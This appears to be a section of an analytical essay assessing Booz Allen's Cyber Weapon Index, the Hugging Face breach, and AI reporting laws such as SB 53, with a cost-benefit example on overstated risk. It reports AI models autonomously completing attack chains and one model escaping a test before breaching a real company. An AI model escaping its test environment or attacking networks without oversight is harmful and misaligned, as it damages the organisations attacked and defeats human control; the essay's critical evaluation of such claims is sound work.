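Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says the consultancy's new Cyber Weapon Index "confirms that autonomous offensive cyber has arrived". Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models, and one, Claude Mythos, completed every stage of an attack.

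The index is the average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in software, and the other measures how far it gets through an attack:

Index = (flaw-finding score + attack score) ÷ 2

Claude Mythos scored 74 on components and 86 on progress towards end-to-end completion, which gives an average index of 80. Averaging the two scores can hide the difference that matters most. A model with scores of 80 and 20 has the same index as one with 20 and 80, although the second gets much further through an attack. Booz Allen publishes both scores, so readers can check for this difference.

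The report's summary claims that a model can now attack "a real network". The body describes the target as a "production-grade enterprise network", meaning one of the quality that businesses use. Booz Allen set the models up as attackers and scored them from the network's own records rather than the models' accounts. That is good practice, but the result still shows only that a model completed an attack from start to finish in a test.

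Booz Allen's real-world evidence is mainly the Hugging Face breach, in which it says a model "autonomously completed the cyber kill chain in the real world" (the kill chain is the sequence of stages in an attack). The breach was real, but it involved OpenAI's models, not Claude Mythos. Booz Allen's summary mentions that the model had escaped from a test but omits that Hugging Face's security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion, as the law firm Allens (2026) reports.

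The index shows that one model could finish an attack on a prepared network, and the breach shows that other models could get deep into a real company. Neither shows that the top-ranked model can reliably attack real organisations, although together they seem to. Reynolds warned about this kind of inference in the opening section.

Booz Allen has a better argument about the other 17 models. It argues that a model can be dangerous without completing an attack, because help with part of one can save attackers time and expertise. This is plausible, but it is a claim about uplift, and the index didn't test any people.

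The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells cybersecurity and AI services to the US government, and its report calls on the United States to speed up the use of AI agents in attack and defence. This is a reason to check the summary's claims against the test results, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Immersive Labs' *The robot did it* offers a very different reading of the breach. It argues that ten years ago people would have treated such an intrusion as a failure of basic security, but now they present it as a demonstration of what AI can do. Immersive Labs sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing the basics. The two readings are compatible, since one breach can reveal both weak security and a capable attacker.

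### What the law makes developers report

Legal reporting duties could help ensure that developers report these conditions with their results. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

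The EU code requires the most detail. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that covers their evaluations, explains why they consider the risks acceptable, and describes the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary of this report. The code defines biological and cyber risks partly in terms of lowering the barriers for attackers, which is a form of uplift, but it lists human uplift studies as only one of several possible evaluation methods, alongside question sets and benchmarks.

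SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These include incidents in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

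SB 53 treats a model helping people cause harm and a model causing harm through its own actions as different dangers, but it doesn't require different evidence for them. A developer could report on biological risk by summarising a model's score on a virology exam. The law does exclude information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion compares what a model tells people with what they could learn elsewhere, but it doesn't cover what they manage to do with the information. New York's law has the same gap.

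The two states also require developers to report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's definition mostly includes deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a breach that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, may not qualify. If the rules don't cover such cases, the public will still depend on companies to voluntarily disclose some of the best evidence about what models do outside tests.

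SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they make them in good faith. But journalists, government agencies and consultancies are responsible for most of the changes in the four cases, and the ban doesn't apply to them. Regulators could still make such mistakes less likely by requiring developers to state, next to each main result, what they compared it with, how many attempts they made, what access the model had at the start and whether its safeguards were on. Developers already have this information, so publishing it would take little effort.

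### Acting before the evidence is complete

People who favour acting on early evidence can point out that defences take longer to build than models take to improve. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in the 18 months an organisation might need to replace an old computer system. If the organisation waited for proof of harm, it would start that work after the first victims had been attacked.

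Forecasters have also tended to expect models to pass tests later than they did, as with Zero Energy and the Virology Capabilities Test. If progress often surprises evaluators in this way, a warning that seems early may turn out to be timely.

Early action can't contain an ability for long, though. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues against treating Mythos as an isolated breakthrough. OpenAI had already introduced its own cybersecurity model, and a Chinese security company had reported significant progress with a system for finding flaws. Restricting one model therefore gives defenders limited time, which helps only if they use it to fix their systems.

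Critics of overstatement also have a strong case, because an exaggerated threat can lead organisations to spend money in the wrong place. An organisation that believes AI can take over any protected network in five hours may buy an expensive new product or decide that defence is hopeless, even though the NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

Restrictions based on a warning can also hurt defenders. OneSource's *AI models are closing the gap to nation state hacking* reports Hugging Face's complaint that guardrails stopped the company from using leading models to respond to the breach, while the attacking models had no such limits. This was one company's experience, but the problem could be common because defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things.

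Repeated exaggeration also damages the credibility of people who issue warnings. Critics of the Mythos restriction were still citing GPT-2 seven years later. If organisations hear that disaster is months away and then notice nothing, they may ignore the next warning, even if the evidence for it is much better.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a precaution can be right even if the claim used to justify it is exaggerated. For example, a hypothetical company faces a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $2 million. Faster patching costs $50,000 a year and halves that chance. A new AI defence system costs $400,000 a year and would remove the rest of the risk.

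| Yearly chance of a breach | Loss avoided by patching ($50,000) | Further loss avoided by the AI system ($400,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% (exaggerated) | $500,000 | $500,000 |

At the true risk, patching is worth twice what it costs, but the AI system is a waste of money. If an alarming report convinces the company that the risk is 50%, it will still be right to patch, but it will also buy the system and lose $300,000 a year. Exaggerating a risk does harm when a decision is expensive enough to depend on the size of the risk.

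Companies can urge caution without exaggerating. Immediately after its warning about GPT-6 Astra, Irregular stated the main limit it had found, which was the model's lack of success against fully hardened targets. In its "cannot rule out" statement in August, OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, so readers had no reason to treat the breach as evidence about the new model.
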